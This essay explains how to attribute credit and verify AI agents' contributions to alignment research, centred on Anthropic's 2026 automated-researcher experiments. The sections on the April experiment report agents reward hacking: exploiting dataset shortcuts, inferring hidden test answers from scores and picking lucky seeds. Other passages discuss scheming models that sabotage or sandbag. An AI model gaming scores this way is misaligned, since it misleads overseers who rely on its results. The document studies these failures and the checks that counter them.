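# Verifying and crediting AI contributions to alignment research

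## Contribution, credit and trust: the questions to keep apart

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and on measuring whether they do. In a typical project, researchers might retrain a language model that flatters its users, then test whether the flattery has stopped or persists in situations the training didn't cover. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI models now propose methods, write the code, run the experiments and draft the papers. Readers of such a paper have to find out both which parts of the result came from the model and whether to believe the result.

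In August 2022 Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI would build a system aligned well enough to make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and its researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing that system's work. They based the plan on their belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. In July 2023 OpenAI founded a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team lasted until May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company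 was moving the team's work into its other research teams. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI never delivered the promised computing power.

The plan continued after the team ended. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, gives March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The company says it already has a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

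### Five contributions to one result

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, had written but not yet published (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The question was how the "personas" a language model can adopt are structured, and how far anyone can control them. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model usage and a budget for rented processors. It read the literature, formed hypotheses much like the original authors' early ones, trained models, sent its drafts to AI reviewers and wrote a paper. Two of the original authors helped to review the paper as if for a leading conference. The paper scored 2 out of 6, a clear rejection, but it contained one finding that interested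 them. Training a model on narrow harmful material can make it misbehave widely, and the agent found that training on the *style* of such material alone did not have that effect.

A result has at least five identifiable parts, and in this case several parties supplied them, so "the AI wrote a paper" is a poor description of what happened.

| Contribution | What it covers | Who supplied it in the personas test |
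|---|---|---|
| Question | Choosing what to find out, and why | The institute's researchers |
| Idea | The hypothesis and the method | The agent |
| Execution | Code, training runs, measurements | The agent, after people patched a bug in its software |
| Checking | Whether the evidence supports the claims | The agent, several AI reviewing tools, then the original authors |
| Writing | The account that others read | The agent, which rewrote an unreadable draft when people asked |

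Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, use a similar four-stage scheme for AI-assisted results in information theory, treating idea and execution together as the "solution". Separating them is useful for alignment research because models' shares of the two seem to differ so much. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, and models did 96–99% of the execution. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that build benchmarks, likewise found that human direction mattered most at the idea stage.

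The line between setting a goal and carrying it out is less clear than those percentages make it look. Kim and colleagues also examined the specific requirements that a piece of work had to meet within its overall goals, and found that models had introduced 47% of them in the data-analysis chats. In an alignment experiment, such requirements include which test cases to exclude and how evasive an answer must be before it counts as deceptive. A researcher can set the question and approve the plan without noticing that the model made the choice that determines the result.

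### Cause, credit and responsibility

Even when everyone agrees on who did what, three questions remain, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all. The first is who caused the result, which is a matter of fact about how it came to exist. The second is who deserves credit, meaning public recognition for a contribution, which depends on what a research community chooses to reward. The third is who has a duty to answer for the result's correctness and fix it if it is wrong. This responsibility depends on who has accepted it or who holds it under the rules.

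*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a case where these questions have different answers. A physicist supervised an agent that built scientific software. The agent accounted for most of the working time, but the physicist stepped in at three decisive points: to redesign the architecture, to reject a patch that hid a problem, and to identify the correct formula. Both plainly caused the result. The paper gives the physicist more of the credit, arguing that credit should depend on how hard a contributor is to replace and that any capable coding agent could have fixed the bugs. It holds the physicist solely responsible, because the agent did not ask unprompted whether the whole approach was right and could not defend an answer.

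One can accept that conclusion about responsibility and still dispute the credit. The comparison is lopsided because it addresses whether another agent could have replaced this one, but not whether another physicist could have replaced this physicist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a demanding test for giving an AI system substantive credit. There must be evidence that the system generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof and produced the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. That paper, too, treats legal responsibility as a separate matter. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) goes further in separating credit from responsibility. It proposes that, for each AI contribution, papers name a human who must verify it but who may have had no part in the idea.

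Credit and responsibility are also separate, and one can go wrong without the other. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a peer reviewer who submits model-generated objections and cannot explain them when challenged. The reviewer is formally responsible for a judgement that nobody holds. In Ye's opposite case, a journalist understands and stands behind every line of an article but loses professional credit once colleagues learn that AI helped draft it.

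Who contributed to a result does not determine whether it is true. Tian and Narayanan illustrate this with a lemma, a small theorem that a larger proof relies on. If an AI supplies the lemma and the human authors check it, the proof is sound, and the lemma still came from the AI. If they leave the lemma unchecked, the theorem remains unverified, even if people wrote the rest of the proof. Good conduct does not guarantee a correct result either. Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' logs for reward hacking, which here would have meant hiding or misreporting experiments to make a paper look stronger, and found no significant cases. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every number, but the reviewers still found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

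A successful check can also mislead if it checks the wrong thing. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish the claim an author makes, the artefact a computer runs and the verdict the computer returns. They tried this distinction on a deliberately simple claim, that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for non-negative $x$ is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.3679. Software proved the claim false when 0.37 was read as exact and true when it was read as rounded. Both verdicts are correct, and only the author can say which claim was meant. In alignment research, the claim might be that a model has become more honest, the artefact a set of test questions, and the verdict a score, which can be accurate even if the claim is false.

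### Why "the model's share" has no single value

It would be convenient to express contributions as percentages, say 60% human and 40% model. The natural way to calculate them is to ask what would have happened without the model. Let $v$ be the value of what a group achieves, with 1 for reaching the result and 0 for failing. A party's *counterfactual contribution* is $v$ with everyone present minus $v$ with that party removed.

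Suppose a human and a model together achieve a result with a value of 1, and neither could have achieved any of it alone. Without the model, the human achieves 0, so the model's counterfactual contribution is 1 − 0 = 1, or 100%. The same calculation gives the human 100%, for a total of 200%. The two figures need not sum to 100% because each compares the result with a different hypothetical, one without the model and one without the human. Counterfactual contributions can also sum to zero. Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either man were removed, the other would still have invented calculus, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero.

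Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory that always divides the total exactly. It imagines the parties joining the project one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. If the human joins first, the model's arrival adds everything; if the model joins first, the human's does. The average is half each. This repairs the sum, but the model's share still depends on how one describes the team and the alternatives:

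| Situation | Each model's counterfactual contribution | Each model's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| One human and one model, both needed | 100% | 50% |
| Two humans and one model, all needed | 100% | 33% |
| One human and one model, either enough alone | 0% | 50% |
| One human needed, plus either of two equivalent models | 0% | 17% |

The model did the same work in the first two rows, but the second counts the human side as two people instead of one team. The last row is probably the most realistic, since several companies sell models of similar ability. In that row, the work requires an AI model, but no particular one. Other measures give different numbers. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a "degree of responsibility", due to Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which depends on how many other things would have to change before removing one cause made a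 difference. By that measure, the human and the model in the first row both get the maximum score.

Even a perfect measure of how much each contributor caused would not show how to divide the blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that dividing responsibility by Shapley value may give most of the blame to whoever contributed most to a task, which is not how people ordinarily judge a colleague who did most of the work.

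Some researchers still want a number for the AI's share of the work. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), systematic tracking of provenance would let software assign fractional credit automatically. Software could do this once someone had chosen a rule for dividing credit, but the provenance data don't determine which rule to use. Tian and Narayanan point out that measuring contribution by hours, words, proof steps or originality gives different splits. Eigner and colleagues refuse to report an overall "AI share" because they see no common unit for a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and an author's final approval. Their position is stronger, because a statement of who supplied each of the five contributions tells a reader more than a percentage does and doesn't hide a choice of formula.

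### What a provenance record can settle

Such a statement needs evidence. A provenance record consists of the prompts, logs, code versions and drafts that show how a result came about. Eigner and colleagues propose condensing it into a "dialog report", which quotes the human verbatim, counts how often the human or the AI redirected the other, and lists what each contributed at each turning point.

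A good record shows who first proposed the method, which run produced the published figure, and how many runs failed before it. It also shows faults that readers can't see in the finished paper. For example, the agent in the personas test had budgeted 42 hours for open-ended exploration, but its log shows that it settled on a method after five hours.

Records can also be used to check people's memory of who contributed what. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own chats with an AI, the participants' estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample was small, and another language model had produced the analysis, though its labels passed more than 90% of the researchers' manual checks.

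A log shows only what happened, however, and a counterfactual contribution depends on what would have happened otherwise, so measuring it takes an experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports one such experiment at Anthropic. Starting some automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction) from human ideas did not improve results. A log also doesn't show whether the person who approved a result understood it. Ye proposes naming the particular judgements that somebody must be able to explain and defend, rather than logging every prompt.

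Giving people less credit when they admit to AI help also has a practical weakness, because they will do the work in private tools that leave no log. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists similarly kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might think they were lazy.

### When the researcher is related to its subject

In most fields, people can trust a properly checked result regardless of who produced it. Alignment research is different because the contributor may belong to the same family of models as the system under study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes an arrangement that laboratories may be heading for, in which many copies of one model, Agent N, work with people on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Their studies feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the successor is to be scheming,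 or roughly, pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. A mistake in one round can therefore affect which model does the research in the next, and the arrangement works only if the first agent in the chain is not scheming.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, explains in a 2025 essay why AI contributions to research are harder to trust. People judge research partly by its content and partly by the process behind it. They usually have good evidence that a human colleague made an honest attempt, but less evidence that an AI did. A scheming model might sabotage the work or deliberately underperform.

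An AI reviewer can misjudge another AI's work without any bad intent. OpenAI's 2022 plan listed the risk that AI evaluators would amplify their own subtle biases, and Eigner and colleagues warn that an AI auditor trained like the AI it audits may share its blind spots. How often this happens is an open question, and the personas test gives some reason not to assume the worst. One reviewer in that test was a subagent called up by the research agent, and it never recommended acceptance. The most lenient reviewer was an outside tool, and the agent gave its praise too much weight. But both papers in the study were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the subagent was recognising poor work or would have rejected anything.

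In alignment research, a record of which model did what helps readers decide whether to believe a result, as well as how to divide credit for it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* asks papers to state the exact version, instructions and settings of every model involved. This is more detail than dividing credit requires, but readers need at least this much to tell whether the model that checked a safety result is closely related to the model the result is about.

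## Anthropic's April 2026 experiment: nine Claude agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine AI agents spent five days on an open problem in alignment research. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days on the same problem, and the agents' score was about four times theirs. The team ran the experiment with and without one of the human contributions, a choice of research directions, so readers can measure how much that choice mattered. The team also published the ways agents raised their scores without making progress on the problem.

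### Weak-to-strong supervision

People train today's language models partly by rating their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. They may not be able to if a future model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to study that situation before it arises. In this setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, a small model takes the place of the human, a larger one takes the place of the superhuman model, and researchers measure how much the larger model learns from the less capable one.

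The larger model might simply learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expected better because a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training text, possibly including the difference between correct and incorrect code. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate the task, and labels that are usually right may be enough for that. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. An adjustment that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is close to the task the April agents worked on.

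Measuring the effect takes three trained models. Researchers first train the small model on correct answers, which makes it the weak teacher. They then have it label fresh examples, errors included, and train the large model on those labels to produce the student. Finally they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find the best it can do, the ceiling. Later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) use the same steps and the same score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

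$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A PGR of 0.23 means the student gets 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4% right. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the 2023 work on openly available models, points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. A student that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR.

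Since PGR is a ratio, it exaggerates small differences when the gap is narrow. A fluke that adds one point to the student's accuracy raises its PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.25 when the gap is 4 points.

A high PGR would also be limited evidence about superhuman models. Burns and colleagues warn that small models may make different kinds of mistakes from human supervisors. They add that the large model has already read many human-level answers in pretraining, so its abilities may be easier to draw out than those of a model whose abilities exceed anything people have written.

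### Two researchers, then nine agents

Wen and colleagues used two Qwen models that anyone can download. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had four billion. Both were small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

The team built three datasets of two-way choices: which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each dataset included test data kept out of training. Half of the test data resembled the training data, and half came from different sources or harder problems. The agents worked on the chat data, and the team reserved the mathematics and coding data to check whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere.

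Two of the researchers first tuned four methods from earlier papers. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another trained it only on the labels the teacher was confident about. A third tried to draw out what the strong model knew without using any labels, and the last trained the strong model to write critiques to help the teacher. After seven days, the researchers' best PGR on the chat data was 0.23.

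The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. An agent could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit and receive a PGR each time. The team removed the correct answers from the workspaces but did not prescribe a workflow, so each agent decided when to test an idea with little compute and when to do a full training run. Over five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

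That cost covers model usage and computing. It excludes the human work of building the datasets and the scoring system, which the team says took substantial effort.

The human and agent scores are also less directly comparable than they appear. The researchers spent their week tuning other people's methods, so their 0.23 shows how well those methods can work after that much tuning and is little evidence of what a researcher could invent. The agents then started from the researchers' code. A forum post from the same month, *takes on automating alignment*, guesses that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments, but nobody has tested this. If the guess is right, the agents' advantage came more from the number of attempts than from the quality of their ideas. Their speed and price would still matter, because few laboratories would pay people to run that many experiments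 at $22 an hour.

### What the directions were worth

Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents with a different research direction for each agent, and another team without assigned directions. The directions were short and deliberately vague. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives two examples. One agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was told to think about weighting some training examples more heavily than others.

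The team with directions improved faster and finished higher, at 0.97. According to Anthropic, the team without them reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, or a little under 0.69. Removing the directions therefore lowered the score by at least 0.28, which is their counterfactual contribution and more than the researchers scored after a week of tuning. Without the agents, the score would have been 0.23, assuming the researchers would have made no progress in five more days, so the agents' counterfactual contribution was 0.74. The two contributions overlap because directions are worth nothing without an agent to follow them. Each figure also rests on a single team of agents, so luck could account for part of the difference.

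The assigned directions seem to have helped by keeping the agents on different methods. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the agents were spread across the families at each moment. Entropy is zero when all nine agents are working in one family and about 3.2 bits when each is working in a different one. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. The team calls this entropy collapse, and assigning directions prevented it.

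If variety was what mattered, the human contribution at this point took little expertise, and a random list of topics might have worked as well. The researchers consider it debatable whether automated research needs taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, or only diversity. During development, more detailed guidance made results worse. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, and much worse when they had to choose from a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice. The team didn't repeat these comparisons at full scale, but the results are consistent with the August follow-up by Chen and colleagues, where human ideas didn't help either.

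People did much more in this research than propose directions, which Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, treats as their only meaningful role in *Import AI 454*. They chose the problem and the score, both introduced in a 2023 paper that two of the five researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had helped to write. They picked the models, tuned the baselines and built the datasets. They removed patterns in the data that would have given answers away, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They also decided which of the agents' results to throw out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people still set the targets and the general directions.

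Choosing the problem was an especially large contribution because few alignment problems would have suited the agents so well. The researchers call weak-to-strong supervision an outcome-gradable task, meaning that success can be measured by a score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

The agents still did a considerable share of the work. Starting from a phrase or two, they formed specific hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the experiments, diagnosed failures and decided what to try next. They also checked some of their own work, usually by removing parts of a method to see whether the score fell.

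### Overlap Density, step by step

The researchers describe five of the agents' methods in detail. All five deal with the problem that some of the teacher's labels are wrong and nobody has marked which ones.

| Method | PGR on chat data | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | Find a pattern inside the strong model that separates better from worse replies, then favour answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places |
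| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, and correct the labels |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Train only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's own sense of what is similar |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Train on the teacher's most confident labels first, then more gently on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Trust a label less if training on it teaches the model little |

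Overlap Density works as follows.

1. Run every training example through the strong model before any training, and save the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers. Examples that the model treats as similar get similar lists.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the teacher's labels from these lists. Apply it only to examples it hasn't trained on, and give each example a higher mark the more strongly the classifier predicts its label.
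3. Find each example's nearest neighbours, the ones with the most similar lists, and record what share of them have the same label.
4. Record how near those neighbours are. Examples in crowded regions get a higher mark than isolated ones.
5. Look at how confident the teacher was. The best mark goes to labels that the teacher was about 89% sure of, on the theory that near-certainty may come from a superficial shortcut and that a label close to 50% is mostly noise.
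6. Put the four marks on a common scale, add them up with weights, and keep the top half of the examples, balanced between the two possible answers.
7. Train the strong model on that half, with the teacher's labels unchanged.

If the teacher labelled the first of two replies as better but chose the second in nine of the ten most similar examples, the label gets a mark of only 0.1 in step 3. It will probably do badly in step 2 as well, and the method will tend to drop the example. The strong model's measure of similarity filters out some of the weak model's mistakes before training begins. None of the seven steps uses a correct answer, but the agents could adjust settings such as the weights in step 6 and see the effect on a score that did depend on the correct answers.

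Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple but describe a few as "alien", giving Overlap Density as an example. Much of that idea has precedents, however. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had introduced the term "overlap density" for the same problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. By overlap they meant examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use to label them correctly, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can learn. They argued that the strong model can surpass the weak one because of such examples. Their algorithm for finding them first sets aside the examples on which the weak model is unsure, which probably contain only hard patterns. It then searches the rest for those that most resemble the ones set aside.

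The agents' method uses different signals, but some of them aren't new either. EleutherAI had trained the same kind of simple classifier on a strong model's internal representations and also compared neighbours' labels. It used each technique to drop the 10% of examples whose labels looked most doubtful, with poor results. The agents combined such signals with two others and discarded half of the data.

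It is fair to say that the agents adapted and combined known parts, as researchers often do, and got a much better result on this dataset. It is harder to establish whether an agent started from the 2024 paper. A log would show a search for the paper, but not whether the model had learned the idea from it in training and reproduced it without looking anything up. Any provenance record for a language model's work has this gap.

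The MDL Curriculum is even closer to earlier work. It is a variation on one of the researchers' own baselines, training on confident labels, but it scored 0.68, while no baseline had scored above 0.23. This somewhat supports the guess that people would have done much better with more attempts. It could also mean that the agents' scores were partly luck.

### How agents raised the score without solving the problem

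The team found several kinds of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

Some agents exploited shortcuts in the datasets. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one, so a student could score well without learning anything from its teacher. With the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student and so did not test weak supervision. Agents also inferred some of the hidden test answers from the scores the server returned.

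Picking the best random seed is a subtler problem. A seed is a number that fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Runs of the same method with different seeds get somewhat different scores. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.50 and chance typically moves a single run by 0.05 in either direction. An agent that runs it 100 times and reports the best score will report about 0.63 on average, even though the method has not improved. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent used the luckiest model to train the next generation of models, then repeated the process.

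Unlimited scoring made this possible. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and keep a separate test set for the final measurement. The agents used one set for both, and the team concedes that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Limiting submissions wasn't a practical remedy, because the hacks stopped only at very severe limits, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept hacking. Burns and colleagues had also scored their methods against the correct answers many times in 2023, but they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

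The researchers hadn't predicted any of these hacks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Anthropic says the hacks don't invalidate the results because the team detected and disqualified the affected entries. Disqualification removes flagrant cases, such as running code to read off answers, but not hacks that nobody noticed. It also leaves the milder effect of luck, since 0.97 is the best of a great many scores on the same test. An outsider with a complete log of submissions could estimate how much of that score was luck.

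The half of each test that came from different sources or harder problems gave less protection than one might expect against methods that exploited patterns in the data. On mathematics and coding, these methods did well on that half too, because it contained the same patterns. The team concluded that others should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets. In the August follow-up, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark throughout and had a monitor approve the agents' code before each run.

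### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers ran such a test in April by applying two methods that agents had developed on the chat data to the mathematics and coding datasets. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to add or remove any part of a method.

According to Anthropic, the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues traced this failure to the method relying heavily on the strong model's guesses without any training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

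The best method's score of 0.94 on another subject is the strongest evidence that the agents had found something real, because lucky seeds and leaked answers from the chat test can't explain it. But both models were the same as before, so the result couldn't show whether the method depended on that pair.

The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's training system and a dataset about which chat replies are more helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to get a useful signal out of the model. The method depends on how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to another, and they had measured this only by making it choose between "A" and "B" in a single step. Letting the model reason first might have worked better. This explanation is plausible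 and resembles the reason for the failure on code, but nobody has confirmed it.

Accounts of this test differ on which method it used. Anthropic says it was the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. The technical post instead names EM Posterior, which scored 0.78 on the chat data, compared with 0.97 for the best method. If the technical post is right, the production test is not direct evidence against the method behind the headline result, but that method also has no result on a production model.

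Wen and colleagues conclude more broadly that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on, and they recommend giving agents several datasets from the start. Results may also depend on model size. Approaches based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mostly failed on the small models but might work on larger ones. A search confined to small models could therefore miss methods that would work on larger models, as well as turn up some that wouldn't.

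### Checking took less time than inventing

The researchers report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than they would have needed to devise the methods themselves. This weakly supports OpenAI's 2022 belief that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. The support is weak because the researchers didn't time their verification and never did the work of devising the methods. Their statement also covers only the methods and results, not the separate job of making the score trustworthy, during which they were repeatedly surprised.

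The methods in the April experiment were easy to follow, partly because the agents used familiar ideas such as consistency checks and probability theory. The methods' complexity, measured by code length and Claude's ratings, increased early on but then levelled off while the scores kept rising. The concern had been that agents would accumulate dozens of tricks that nobody could understand or reuse.

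Wen and colleagues don't expect this to last. They write that if developers reward agents only for outcomes, ideas that are hard to verify will eventually emerge, and science will become a matter of raising a score without understanding why it rises. Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science" and adds that the ideas could also be corrupted in ways that are hard for people to catch. The researchers suggest training agents to make their work legible to people.

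## Anthropic's August 2026 experiment: checks built into the research

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a larger study than the nine-agent experiment in April. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten known faults, including lying under pressure and flattering the user, out of small language models. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which had to pass a series of checks that the April experiment had mostly lacked. The team also paid 28 researchers for ideas, which allows several comparisons between human and agent contributions.

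All ten faults have public benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Work on these faults is therefore outcome-gradable, unlike the hard-to-supervise work that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses on.

### One method from survey to audit

The agents' best method against deception shows how the system worked. The agents had to fix Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. According to the winning agent's paper, Gemma correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when a user asks, but if the user has it continue a passage claiming that the capital is Sydney, it goes along with the claim. The error is evidently not due to missing knowledge.

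Before the search began, four other agents surveyed earlier research on deception and on safety training in general. They wrote up each method as a short recipe, with advice on when it would help. The survey helps keep agents from spending time reinventing known methods.

Five agents then worked on the fault in parallel, with a shared forum and leaderboard. In each round, an agent picked an idea and wrote a short paper about it before training anything. The paper had to explain the reasoning, cite at least five earlier works and describe the training and the data. The system then froze the text and later published it unchanged beside the result, so an agent couldn't see the result and then invent a reason for having expected it.

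The deception paper proposed training Gemma on its own honest answers. If Gemma answers a plain question correctly, it should learn to give the same answer when the user applies pressure or plants a falsehood. This training could also teach Gemma to contradict everything, so the agent built pairs of examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. Gemma had to correct the false statements and accept the true ones.

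Next, an AI monitor checked the code for forbidden training data. An agent could not write the training answers itself, generate them with a larger model or use any benchmark data. Without this rule, an agent could have taught Gemma to imitate Claude, and a better score would have been weak evidence about the method. Another monitor compared the code with the frozen paper. It rejected a method if the code differed materially from the paper or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent couldn't substitute different code afterwards.

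Every method then got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, so none could win by using more computing power.

Agents handed their trained models to a separate evaluator, which ran the tests itself and returned only overall figures, so no test question reached the agents. In April, agents had instead submitted predictions and worked out some of the hidden answers from the scores. To guard against making a model safer but useless, the evaluator also measured general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged these abilities.

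An agent that is scored repeatedly on the same benchmarks can end up with a method that works well only on those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore withheld one benchmark per fault from the agents. They used it to test the top method on the leaderboard, but also to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of the method they chose.

The last check was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations and tries to draw out bad behaviour from another. The conversations lasted up to five turns. A judge rated the worst behaviour in each from 1 (safest) to 10. The audit guards against fixes that work only on benchmark-style questions, and the team didn't use the audit results to select any method.

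The code monitor, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models, as were the agents whose work they checked. A blind spot shared by Claude models could therefore have affected several checks at once.

### How the score combines several benchmarks

The agents tried to raise a single score for each fault, which combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

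$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, then $c$ = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The formula resembles the PGR, but it divides the improvement by the gap to a perfect score instead of the gap to the best score a strong model can reach.

The evaluator then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ values and takes the $n$th root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero.

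The score is very sensitive to small gains on a lagging benchmark. If the third value rises from 0 to 0.01, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to about 0.14. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored only 26% overall, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents see only one benchmark. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its single benchmark, and its winning method closed 69.4% on the held-out benchmark. But the method did poorly on the two other benchmarks that teams normally had to improve. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. If the researchers had relied on the held-out benchmark alone, they would have mistaken the method for a general fix.

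### Results on ten faults and on larger models

The agents improved the score for every fault, though by very different amounts.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
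| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests that come in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
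| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the team selected for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and made models safer in almost all of the Petri audits.

The audits and the benchmarks sometimes showed different amounts of improvement. On the benchmarks, the agents did about equally well at reducing deception and prompt injection, but the audits showed much less improvement on deception. In three-turn conversations, the deception method lowered Gemma's audit score from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the way to the safest possible score, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The prompt-injection method lowered its model's audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way, compared with 79% on the benchmarks.

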